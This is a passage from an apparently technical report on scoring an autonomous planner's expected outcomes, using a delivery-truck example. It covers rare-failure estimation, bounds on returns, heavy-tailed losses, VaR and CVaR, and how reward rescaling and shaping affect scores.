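Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Suppose one truck run in 1,000 ends in capture. The gang comes within three junctions in 10% of runs, within one junction in 10% of those, and catches the truck in 10% of those. A tester would:

1. Run 1,000 rollouts and save the state of each one in which the gang comes within three junctions.
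2. Start 1,000 new rollouts from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and save those in which the gang comes within one junction.
3. Start another 1,000 from these states and count the captures.
4. Multiply the three observed fractions: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If the three stages were independent, the relative standard error would be about 16%, compared with 58% for 3,000 plain rollouts. The error is likely to be larger in practice because many later rollouts share the same early history. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this kind of nested simulation with adaptive importance sampling.

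Splitting needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Distance from the gang works when the failure is capture. But if the -10,000 came from a brake failure with no earlier signs, splitting would have no intermediate events to save.

Adaptive stress testing gives up on estimating a probability at first and searches for a plausible way to make the system fail. An algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor errors or the gang's turns, and learns which sequences cause trouble. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a related search for the most likely failure. Let c(X) measure how far a run X is from failing. The search then minimizes

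c′(X) = c(X) if the run does not fail, and -p(X) if it does

The first part leads the search towards failure, and the second makes it prefer probable failures over far-fetched ones.

For the example plan, a successful search would show that a loss of 10,000 is possible. That would be enough to stop the planner from reporting an unqualified 1, and it would provide a loss size for the rule of three. The bound would only cover losses up to that size, because the search could have missed a larger one. The number of failures found also can't be used to estimate the probability of failure, because the algorithm was trying to cause them.

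*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system, and a method that generates failure cases with a diffusion model. Both methods found failures where plain sampling found none. Earlier demonstrations had used simpler academic driving software, so this is evidence that the search works on systems people might deploy.

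*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers these methods of finding failures and estimating their probability in one framework, along with formal methods and monitoring during operation. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) applied some of the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, where an unlucky series of observation errors can mislead the controller meant to keep them apart.

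### Predicting where a plan will fail

To predict failures that give no advance signal, Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, used data from worse versions of the same system, which failed often while still in training. They recorded the starting conditions and results of those training runs and used them to train a neural network, f(x), that predicts the probability of failure from starting condition x.

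The tester then draws a starting condition as usual but accepts it only with probability √f(x), so risky starts become more common in the tests. To correct for this, the tester divides each failure by √f(x) and multiplies the final average by the mean of √f over ordinary starts. The square root appears because the tester chooses the start but not the randomness that follows. Up to a constant, the estimator's variance depends on ∫ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx, which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

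One of the two test systems was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. Training used just under 300,000 runs, and the median trained agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Plain testing would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, so an evaluation as long as training could still find no falls. With the predictor, finding a fall by the median agent took an expected 33 runs.

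Uesato and colleagues repeated each evaluation of failure probability many times and checked how often the estimate was within a factor of three of the true value. They had measured the true value separately with 20 million plain runs. To get that close in 95% of evaluations, plain sampling needed 510,000 runs and the predictor method needed 15,000. In a simulated driving task, plain sampling needed 11,000 runs and the predictor method needed 750.

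A factor-of-three error in the estimated failure probability can still change the outcome score substantially. If the true probability in the -10,000 example is 0.001, estimates from 0.00033 to 0.003 are within that margin, and they would give scores from 0.5 down to -0.5.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 plain runs, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so plain testing could not rank those 36. An outcome score that counted only falls would have been 1 for all of them. The predictor method selected an agent at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain testing.

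The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If training removes every common failure and leaves one that no earlier version showed, the predictor may direct the tests away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This limits wasted effort, but it won't catch a failure that the predictor misses and that is too rare for plain sampling to find.

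*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a related method that chooses disturbances throughout a simulated robot-manipulation task, not just the starting condition. At each step, a learned model rates the risk of 1,331 candidate forces. The tester favours risky forces when the highest rating exceeds 0.5 and otherwise samples uniformly. If a run's accumulated weight drops below 0.01, the tester returns to uniform sampling for the rest of the run, which keeps the weights from becoming more uneven.

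### Bounds on the whole distribution of returns

The rule of three works for a single kind of failure when the batch contains no failures of that kind. Many plans have a range of good and bad returns, and the supervisor may want to try several thresholds. A bound on the whole return distribution covers these cases.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, construct one for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Let F_n(z) be the fraction of n rollouts that return z or less. Their upper bound on the true cumulative probability is

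F(z) ≤ F_n(z) + ε for every z at once

with a chosen confidence 1 - δ. A standard formula, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives ε = √(-ln δ / (2n)). Vincent and colleagues use a slightly smaller exact value. For 1,000 rollouts and 95% confidence, the standard formula gives ε ≈ 0.039.

First-order dominance turns this bound into one on the outcome score. The true distribution dominates the worst distribution that the original bound allows, so the score of that worst distribution is a lower bound on the true score. The calculation moves a fraction ε of the probability from the best observed returns to the worst possible return, which must again be known.

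Suppose that 1,000 rollouts of the short cut give 700 returns of 600 and 300 of -1400, with a worst possible return of -6000 and a best of 900. A two-sided 95% band has ε ≈ 0.043. At a threshold of 0, the calculation is:

- Lower end: the excess falls from 420 to 394 and the shortfall rises from 420 to 678, for a score of -0.26.
- Upper end: the excess rises to 459 and the shortfall falls to 360, for a score of 0.12.

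The supervisor would see a score of 0 with an interval from -0.26 to 0.12. Because the band holds at every return simultaneously, the same 1,000 rollouts also give valid intervals for the whole confidence profile. The supervisor can therefore choose a threshold after seeing the results, and the intervals will still be valid.

Such a band works poorly for very rare failures. After 1,000 clean rollouts of the example plan, it still allows up to a 3.9% chance of losing 10,000. This puts the lower bound on the score at -0.95, compared with -0.5 from the rule of three. Raising the lower bound to 0 would take about 1.5 million clean rollouts with the band, compared with 3,000 with the rule of three.

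Romano and Wolf describe how Anderson used the same idea in 1967 to obtain an interval for a mean when the range of values is known. Anderson's interval is safe but wide. For evenly spread values, it needs nearly six times as many samples as an efficient method to reach the same width. Romano and Wolf developed a tighter interval with guaranteed coverage, but it applies to a single mean, and the outcome score combines two means.

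Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on five simulated manipulation tasks after changing the colour of objects or surroundings. For each task, they calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts, and compared them with a reference distribution from 1,000 rollouts. The distribution bounds held in 91% to 97% of cases, which is reasonably close to the intended 95% given 100 repetitions.

They also tested a real robot that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts when another red object was in view, and in 38 of 50 when the added objects were all other colours. The 95% lower bounds on the success probability were 3.5% and 64.1%, respectively. On the odds version's scale, the better result corresponds to an observed score of 0.52, with a lower bound of 0.28.

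### Reporting a score with an interval

A planner that reports only "1" after 1,000 simulated runs without a failure leaves out how low the true score could be. It would be more useful to report "The score is 1, based on 1,000 simulated runs with no failures. It could be as low as -0.5, assuming no loss exceeds 10,000." If no limit on the loss can be justified, the planner can still report an interval for the odds version and state that it has no lower bound above -1 for the order-1 score.

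One observed failure changes the figures less than a supervisor might expect. If one of 1,000 rollouts loses 10,000, the standard binomial calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.0047 on the failure probability. The estimated score drops from 1 to 0, but its lower bound only falls from -0.5 to -0.65.

These intervals hold only if the rollouts are independent and come from the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins. Someone who runs a batch of 1,000 on the example plan, and reruns it whenever a failure appears, has about a 75% chance of getting a batch with no failures within three attempts. If they report only that batch, the rule of three no longer gives a valid bound on the failure rate.

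A supervisor deciding on a single delivery may want one number instead of an interval. If a failure would be severe, the lower end of the interval is probably the safer number to show, although it penalizes plans that the planner has simulated only briefly. Running more rollouts can fix this, and the extra computation is usually a minor expense compared with losing the truck.

### Failures the model does not contain

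All these methods give more accurate estimates of outcomes under the planner's model. Suppose a bridge on the truck's route can't carry the truck's weight, but the model has no weight limits, so the truck crosses safely in every rollout. A tester could force the bridge to collapse in the altered simulation, but the collapse has probability p(x) = 0 under the planner's model. Its importance weight is therefore 0 / q(x) = 0, and it adds nothing to the average shortfall.

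Splitting has no intermediate events that lead to the collapse, and stress testing can only search disturbances that someone has put in the simulator. A bound on the return distribution has the same limit. Vincent and colleagues say their bound holds for the environment that supplied the samples, so they tested the robot directly in the altered settings instead of extrapolating from the original one.

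An evaluator can reserve some probability for failures that nobody has modelled. If a plan always returns +10 in simulation, reserving a probability of 0.001 for a loss of 10,000 lowers its score from 1 to about 0. Running more rollouts cannot establish whether 0.001 is right, so the evaluator has to base the figure on experience with real deliveries or on the judgement of someone who knows the bridge.

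## Heavy-tailed losses and gains

In the rare-failure examples, an evaluator who knew the largest possible loss could work out how low the score might be. Other losses have no obvious maximum, and their probability falls only slowly as they get larger. Israelsen and colleagues note in passing that a return distribution may have no mean or variance. Its partial moments may not exist either.

### The tail index

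A loss L has a power-law tail if the chance of a loss above x falls like x^(-a) for large x. The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. At a = 3, a loss twice as large is an eighth as likely, while at a = 1 it is still half as likely. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which every loss is at least m:

P(L > x) = (m / x)^a, for x of m or more

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses a slightly broader definition that also allows a factor that changes very slowly with x.

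The tail index determines which partial moments are finite. For any order α above 0,

LPM_α = α ∫ x^(α-1) P(shortfall > x) dx, over x from 0 upwards

Far out in the tail, the integrand is proportional to x^(α-1-a), where α is the order and a is the tail index. Its integral to infinity is finite only if the exponent is below -1, so α must be less than a. The default order of 1 therefore requires a tail index above 1, and order 2 requires one above 2. Order 0 works for any tail because it uses only probabilities. The same rule applies to gains and the UPM.

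Suppose a plan gains 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses a Pareto-distributed amount of at least 1, with shape parameter a > 1. With a threshold of 0, the average excess is 1.8. The average loss in a failed run is a/(a - 1), so the average shortfall is 0.1 × a/(a - 1).

| Tail index | Median loss in a failed run | Average loss in a failed run | Order-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
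| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | -1 |

The success probability is 0.9 in every row, so the order-0 score is always 0.8. The typical failure also hardly changes. In the last row, the plan gets the same score as a truck that can never arrive, although the plan succeeds nine times in ten and half its failures lose 2 or less.

Heavy-tailed gains cause the opposite problem. The St. Petersburg lottery pays 2^n with probability 2^(-n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its average prize is infinite. Someone who pays a million to play has a finite average shortfall and an infinite average excess, so the order-1 score is 1, even though the chance of winning back the million is about 1 in 524,000.

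If both partial moments are infinite, the ratio is ∞/∞ and the score is undefined. If the returns are capped and the caps are then raised, the limit of the score depends on how fast one cap rises relative to the other. Suppose gains and losses are equally likely and both follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1 and a minimum of 1. If the same cap B applies to both, the score is 0 for every B. If the cap on gains is B² and the cap on losses is B, the ratio is (1 + 2 ln B) / (1 + ln B), which approaches 2 as B grows, so the score approaches 1/3.

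Chen and Wang point out that first-order stochastic dominance still works when means are infinite, so some comparisons remain possible. In the example, a plan with a = 1 dominates one with a = 0.5, although both score -1.

### Where a planner might meet such tails

With bounded rewards and a step limit, all moments of the return are finite, because T steps of at most r_max each keep the return within T × r_max of 0. Removing the step limit doesn't by itself create a power law. If the truck has a fixed chance p of finishing at each step, the chance of it taking more than n steps is (1 - p)^n, which falls faster than any power of n.

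Heavy tails may be a bigger problem for an evaluator who measures outcomes in money. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of the tail index for real losses: 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber incidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking. Six of the eight banking estimates are below 1, two of them significantly so. One objection to infinite-mean models is that the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang reply that these models often fit the data better, and that imposing a maximum can give varying or misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure that a real data set came from such a model.

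Uncertainty about the model can also create a heavy tail, even when every individual model has a thin one. Suppose the planner doesn't know p, the truck's chance of finishing at each step, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Averaging over p gives

P(more than n steps) = ∫ (1 - p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1), over p from 0 to 1

This tail has index 1. The mean duration is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, although half of all runs finish in a single step. The mean is infinite because a truck with a known p takes 1/p steps on average, and 1/p has an infinite mean when p is uniform.

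A simulation has to cap the number of steps, and the cap affects both the mean duration and the outcome score. The mean duration is about 5.2 with a cap of 100 steps, 9.8 with 10,000 and 14.4 with a million. With the usual truck rewards, no gang and a threshold of 0, the truck meets the threshold if it arrives within ten steps, which it does in 91% of runs. Its order-1 score is 0.50 with a cap of 100 steps, 0.02 with 10,000, -0.24 with a million and -1 without a cap. A designer who chooses the cap only to save computing time therefore also determines whether the supervisor sees a positive or a negative score.

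Pooling the models causes the low score here. For a known p, the mean return is 1000 - 100/p, so the score is positive whenever p is above 0.1. The planner considers it 90% likely that p is above 0.1, yet the pooled score is -1. Here too, a range of scores would be more informative to the supervisor than the pooled score, because the bad result comes only from a small set of models in which the truck hardly ever finishes.

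Completing one delivery also helps, because it makes values of p near 0 much less plausible and raises the tail index from 1 to 2. If that delivery took one step, the mean duration is now 2. The variance stays infinite until the truck completes a second delivery. This works only if the old and new deliveries share the same unknown p.

### Why more rollouts help so little

When losses have a finite variance, the error in an average over N rollouts shrinks like N^(-1/2), so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rollouts. When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks like N^(-(1 - 1/a)). At a = 1.5 this is N^(-1/3), so the same reduction takes a thousand times as many rollouts. At a = 1.1 it takes 100 billion times as many.

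At a = 1, the sample average has no finite limit and grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of failures. In the Pareto example, the true score is -1, but a typical batch of 1,000 rollouts gives a score of about 0.5, and a typical batch of 10,000 gives about 0.35. More than half of all batches would give a positive score until the batch size reached about 100 million rollouts.

Higher-order partial moments make the problem worse, since squaring a loss halves its tail index. An order-2 partial moment converges at the usual rate only if the unsquared loss has a tail index a above 4.

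### Estimators for heavy tails

Changing the estimator can't remove this limit, because a lower bound given in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) applies to every estimator of a mean. If we know only that the losses' moment of order 1 + s has a given finite size, with s between 0 and 1, no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than N^(-s/(1+s)). At a = 1.5, s can be any value below 0.5, and values close to 0.5 give a rate of almost exactly N^(-1/3).

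The median-of-means estimator achieves this rate. It splits the rollouts into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so a few enormous losses can spoil only a few blocks. For 95% confidence, Lugosi and Mendelson use 30 blocks. The method assumes independent rollouts and a finite mean. If the mean is infinite, it still produces a number, but one that depends on the block size.

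Median-of-means has an advantage over the plain average mainly at high confidence. For N losses with standard deviation σ, the guaranteed error at 95% confidence is about 9.8σ/√N for median-of-means, worse than the plain average's 4.5σ/√N. At 99.9% confidence, it is about 15σ/√N for median-of-means and 32σ/√N for the plain average. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) reports that estimators given a bound on the moments in advance can achieve the best constant, while median-of-means loses some precision but needs no such bound.

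A more serious drawback for outcome assessment is that median-of-means can ignore the rollout the supervisor most needs to know about. If 1 of 1,000 rollouts loses 10,000, then 29 of the 30 blocks contain no failure, so the median shortfall is 0 and the score is 1. Median-of-means is therefore a poor choice when failures are rare, though it is reasonable when many rollouts fail and the sizes of their losses vary widely.

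Truncation replaces every loss above some limit B with B. This makes the average easy to estimate, but it leaves out B^(1-a)/(a - 1) of the average Pareto loss. With B = 100, the omitted part is 0.2 out of 3 at a = 1.5, and the score rises only from 0.71 to 0.73. At a = 1.1 it is 6.3 out of 11, and the score rises from 0.24 to 0.59. At a = 1, the score is 0.53 with a limit of 100 and 0.28 with a limit of 10,000. Truncation assumes that losses above B don't matter or can't happen. If an insurer pays everything above 100, the truncated score is correct for the bakery. If B is only a convenient round number, the score depends largely on that choice.

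The third approach is to estimate the tail index from the largest losses and extrapolate. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the k largest losses, subtracts the logarithm of the smallest of them, and inverts the result. Chen and Wang suggest choosing k between 1% and 5% of the sample, in a range where the estimate is stable. A related method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a high threshold. Extreme-value theory supports this fit for a wide class of distributions.

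Both methods assume that the tail follows its limiting shape within the range of the data. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, warn that real losses may be strictly Pareto only above a very large threshold. Chen and Wang add that the Hill estimate may have no stable range and that a common graphical check of the generalized Pareto fit fails when the mean is infinite.

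Sampling error is a problem even when the model is right. The Hill estimator's standard error is about a/√k. With 1,000 rollouts, k = 50 and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval for the tail index runs from about 0.8 to 1.4. In the Pareto example, the order-1 score could then be anything from -1 to 0.67. An interval that wide is still useful, because a supervisor who sees it knows not to rely on the order-1 score.

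### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Robotics researchers more often describe bad outcomes with two measures from finance. For a cost C and a small tail fraction β:

- The value at risk, VaR_β, is the smallest cost that C exceeds with probability at most β.
- The conditional value at risk, CVaR_β, is the average cost in the worst fraction β of cases. Some authors call it expected shortfall.

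Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give a formula for CVaR that shows its connection with partial moments. At the minimizing value, it becomes

CVaR_β = VaR_β + E[max(C - VaR_β, 0)] / β

The expectation in the CVaR formula is an order-1 LPM with the threshold at the value at risk, so CVaR, like the default outcome score, is finite only if the tail index is above 1.

In the Pareto example, 10% of runs fail, so the 5% value at risk is the median loss in a failed run. As a falls from 3 to 1, it rises only from 1.26 to 2. The 5% CVaR is a/(a - 1) times as large, which gives 1.9 at a = 3, 4.8 at a = 1.5 and 20.7 at a = 1.1, and it is infinite at a = 1. If a could be close to 1, a planner can still report the success probability and one or two values at risk, which exist however heavy the tail is.

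Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask which measures a robot should use. They imagine a certification agency that demands a deposit ρ(C) to cover the costs a robot may cause, and propose six axioms for the deposit:

- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much in every situation needs at least as large a deposit.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost c adds c to the deposit.
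- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Law invariance: equal cost distributions need equal deposits.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. The mean plus the variance, a common measure in robotics, fails monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. The second set is never better, but its mean plus variance is lower, 3.44 compared with 3.75.

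Value at risk is not subadditive, so the figure for two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. If each of two independent trucks has a 4% chance of losing 100, the 5% value at risk is 0 for each truck alone. The chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so the joint figure is 100. Value at risk also ignores how bad the tail is. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10,000,000,000 with the same probabilities. The 30% value at risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second is rated less risky.

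These are good reasons to prefer CVaR when it is finite. Majumdar and Pavone assume a finite set of outcomes, so the mean is always finite in their comparison. They justify subadditivity by arguing that one robot can hedge against another's failure, but this intuition fails for very heavy tails. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, show that spreading exposure over several independent Pareto losses with infinite means makes a large total loss more likely, whatever threshold counts as large. At a = 1, a bakery exposed to one such loss has a 10% chance of losing more than 10. If its exposure is split equally between two, the chance is 11.5%. Value at risk is higher when the exposure is split, while CVaR is infinite either way.

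Majumdar and Pavone also show that repeated assessments can be inconsistent. They construct a task in which the CVaR of the final cost is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every state the robot could reach one step later. Applying a risk measure at each step avoids such reversals, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### Tail risk in robot verification

The difference between value at risk and CVaR matters when engineers test a robot on a sample of runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the largest cost in 300 independent runs is at least the 1% value at risk with 95% probability, whatever the shape of the tail. Akella and colleagues describe using 300 simulated runs this way to check controllers for a four-legged robot and a multi-robot system, then confirming the bounds with 20,000 more. To bound CVaR from samples, they also need to know the maximum cost.

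In one case study, Akella and colleagues compared two lane-keeping controllers on a left turn in a driving simulator, with 1,000 runs each. The first stayed in its lane in 97.5% of runs and the second in 86.3%, but the second had the better average margin. The upper bounds on value at risk and CVaR were both better for the first controller. Akella and colleagues suspect that the second has a long tail of risky behaviour early in the turn. Choosing by success rate alone would have led to the same controller as choosing by the tail measures.

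Planners that use CVaR while moving make similar assumptions. *RCSP* (2026), a method for navigating among moving obstacles, sorts the risks in its sampled futures and averages the largest. It assumes that rewards and risks are bounded. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) includes a correction for heavy tails, but its formula covers only tail indices above 1. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends both measures for heavy-tailed distributions, but for CVaR this holds only when the tail index is above 1.

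Even a finite CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on few of the rollouts. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the effective sample size is βN, so 1,000 rollouts provide only about 10 useful values at the 1% level. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore combines CVaR with formal verification. It trains a wheeled robot under a CVaR limit, then verifies the whole set of actions the policy could produce when its observations are uncertain.

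## Comparing scores across tasks and reward scales

A bakery with several trucks may get scores for different routes from planners whose designers chose different reward values. The dispatcher can use those scores to rank the routes only if a higher score reflects a better plan rather than just a different reward scale.

### Changing the units

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, so that each return Z becomes cZ. If the user's threshold also changes from z* to cz*, every margin becomes c(Z - z*). Each return stays on its side of the threshold, c times as far away, and so

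UPM_α becomes c^α × UPM_α

LPM_α becomes c^α × LPM_α

The factor c^α cancels in the ratio. Adding a constant b to every return and to the threshold has no effect either, because (Z + b) - (z* + b) = Z - z*. Any combination of the two changes therefore leaves the score the same, for any order α and steepness k.

The threshold has to be rescaled by the same factor as the returns. Dividing all the truck's rewards by 100 turns the short cut's returns of 600 and -1400 into 6 and -14. A threshold of 0 stays the same, but a threshold of -500 has to become -5. If the dispatcher leaves it at -500, every run exceeds it and the score rises from 0.48 to 1. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, warn that arbitrary rescaling can drastically alter how a user should interpret the score. The warning applies when the threshold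 stays fixed, or when a designer rescales only some of the rewards.

### Changing the rewards but not the plan

Capping the gains changes the score even if the plan stays the same. In the test case with returns of -5 or 25 at even odds and a threshold of 0, the score is 2/3. Capping gains at 5 reduces the average excess from 12.5 to 2.5, which equals the average shortfall, so the score drops to 0. The odds version is 0 with or without the cap.

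Designers routinely adjust rewards in this way. When DeepMind trained one program design on many Atari games, it clipped every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to -1 so that the same training settings would work for all of them. An outcome score computed from clipped rewards would depend on how often the program gained or lost points and hardly at all on how many points it gained or lost each time.

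Israelsen and colleagues note that designers can shift or rescale rewards in infinitely many ways without affecting what the agent does. Adding a constant at every step is one such way if every run has the same length, but it can change how well the agent must do to reach a given threshold. Conlon and colleagues' simulated drone, for example, flies missions of exactly 60 seconds. It earns 10 for each target it visits and, according to the printed formula, 0.004 for every second in which its battery level is at least 0, which is always the case. The battery term adds 0.24 to every return and can't influence the flying. If the term were 100 times larger, it would add 24 and still not influence the flying, but the drone would need to visit only one target instead of three to reach a threshold of 30.

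A constant added to every step's reward raises the returns of long runs more than those of short ones. Adding 100 per step to the truck's rewards cancels the step penalty, but it raises the safe road's return by 1000 and the short cut's returns by only 400, so no single change to the threshold corrects both. It also changes which route the planner prefers. Israelsen and colleagues mention that removing the step penalty makes it hard to set a consistent threshold.

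Potential-based reward shaping avoids the change of preference. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how a designer can reward progress during a task without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for every state, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted return:

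Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) - Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) - Φ(s_0), summing over t from 0 to T - 1

If the potential is 0 in every final state, whether capture or arrival, the return of every run from the same start s_0 changes by -Φ(s_0). The ranking of policies stays the same, but a fixed threshold now corresponds to a different return on the original scale.

If the truck's potential is -100 times the number of steps left on the shortest road, and there is no discounting, then shaping adds 400 to every return because the truck starts four steps away.

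| Rewards | Safe road returns | Short cut returns | Short cut's score at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 600 or -1400 | 0 |
| Step penalty removed | 1000 | 1000 or -1000 | 0.4 |
| Shaping added | 400 | 1000 or -1000 | 0.4 |

With shaping, the two roads still have equal means, and moving the threshold to 400 restores the original scores. But the correction depends on where the truck starts. A truck that starts nine steps away gains 900, so a dispatcher comparing trucks across the city would need a different threshold for each depot.

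A further problem arises if the solver discounts and the outcome score does not, as in the truck example. The undiscounted sum of the shaping rewards is then

-Φ(s_0) - (1 - γ)[Φ(s_1) + … + Φ(s_{T-1})]

which depends on the route. At γ = 0.9, every step that the truck spends four junctions from the goal adds 40. A truck that circles there for ten steps gains 400, and no change to the threshold can correct this for all runs at once. The simplest solution is to train with the shaped rewards and compute the score from the original ones.

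### Longer tasks

Suppose the margin on one delivery follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Its average distance from the threshold is about 0.896, so the score is 0.5 / 0.896, or about 0.56. If we add up 16 such independent deliveries and set the threshold for the total at 16 times the threshold for one, the total margin has a mean of 8 but a standard deviation of only 4, because random variations in the deliveries partly cancel. The score for the total is about 0.99.

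The truck has not become any better at making deliveries. Reporting the average margin per delivery doesn't help, because dividing by 16 only changes the units. A longer task moves the score further from 0, so with a mean margin of -0.5, the score would fall from -0.56 to -0.99 instead.

How far the score moves depends on how strongly the deliveries' outcomes are correlated. If one storm affects all 16 equally, the total is 16 times a single margin and the score stays at 0.56. If the correlation between any two deliveries is 0.3, the score for 16 is about 0.80, and adding more deliveries would never raise it above about 0.82.

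The total also doesn't show how individual deliveries will turn out, which a customer might want to know. Each delivery has a 69% chance of meeting its own standard, so the chance that all 16 do is about 0.3%, even though the day as a whole scores 0.99.

When a single failure ends the task, extra length lowers the score. If the truck has a 98% chance of surviving each leg, a one-leg trip has an odds-version score of 0.96. A 16-leg trip succeeds 72% of the time and scores 0.45. A long task can therefore score higher or lower than a short one even when the planner handles each part equally well.

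### Whether 0.6 means the same on two tasks

At order 1 and k = 1, a score of 0.6 means that the average excess is four times the average shortfall in any task. Plans with the same score can still have different probabilities of success, as the steady plan and the long shot did.

For scores of 0.6 on two tasks to express similar confidence, several other things have to match:

- The thresholds express the same kind of standard. Breaking even on one task isn't comparable with a safety minimum on another.
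- Within each task, a loss that is twice as large in reward is about twice as bad for the user.
- Both scores cover a comparable amount of work, such as one delivery or one day.
- The two models are about equally reliable, and the planner ran enough rollouts on each.

Even then, the scores don't measure how much is at stake, because they don't depend on units. A manager with one truck to assign should compare the scores and also each task's average gain over its threshold, E[Z] - z*, measured in a common currency. The odds version needs fewer conditions, because a score of 0.6 always means an 80% chance of meeting the threshold under the model, but "success" must still be equally demanding on both tasks.

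In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir relied on comparisons of this kind in a simulated search-and-rescue delivery. A robot on a 50-by-50 grid could take its cargo to any of three goals, and chose the one with the highest score. The comparison was reasonable because the three tasks shared a map, a kind of cargo, a model and a standard. Comparing scores from different kinds of self-assessment is harder to justify. Israelsen and Ahmed let each factor in their framework have its own scale, as long as it is clear which direction means more confidence, so an outcome score of 0.6 isn't necessarily better than a solver-quality score of 0.5.

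### Ranking outcomes instead of adding rewards

Generalized outcome assessment (GOA), the version that ranks classes of outcomes, doesn't use reward units. It also lets the user ask about one result of a complicated mission at a time. For example, the user can ask whether the drone will land with 40% of its battery left, which its total reward wouldn't show.

GOA takes four steps:

1. Simulate the task many times and record an outcome the user cares about, such as the battery level at the end.
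2. Sort the possible outcomes into classes that don't overlap and that cover everything that can happen.
3. Rank the classes from least to most desirable, z = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the user pick the lowest acceptable class, z*.
4. Compute the ratio of two discrete partial moments, then map it to the scale from -1 to 1 as before.

With P(z) for the share of rollouts in class z, the discrete partial moments are

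DUPM = Σ (z - z* + 1) P(z), over classes from z* upwards

DLPM = Σ (z* - z) P(z), over classes below z*

The "+1" gives outcomes in the threshold class, z*, a nonzero weight. Continuous returns don't need it, because the probability of landing exactly on the threshold, where the margin is 0, is normally 0. But a class can contain a large share of the runs, and without the extra 1, outcomes in z* would have a weight of 0 even though the user has declared them acceptable. With it, each weight is the number of ranks an outcome would have to move to switch between acceptable and unacceptable. An outcome in z* becomes unacceptable if it drops one rank, and an outcome in the class below becomes acceptable if it rises one rank, so both have a weight of 1.

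Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the threshold is class 2. Then DUPM = 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2 and DLPM = 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The ratio is 4 and the score is 0.6. Without the "+1", the ratio would be about 1.67 and the score 0.25. With only two classes, failure and success, the GOA ratio is the odds of success.

The extra term also moves the balance point. Subtracting the two sums gives

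DUPM - DLPM = E[z] - z* + P(z ≥ z*)

so the score can be positive when the average rank is below the threshold, as long as the gap is smaller than the probability of success. Conlon and colleagues' drone, flying in strong wind, visited 2.5 targets on average in simulation. For a standard of three targets, its score was close to 0, as the formula predicts if about half the runs reach three.

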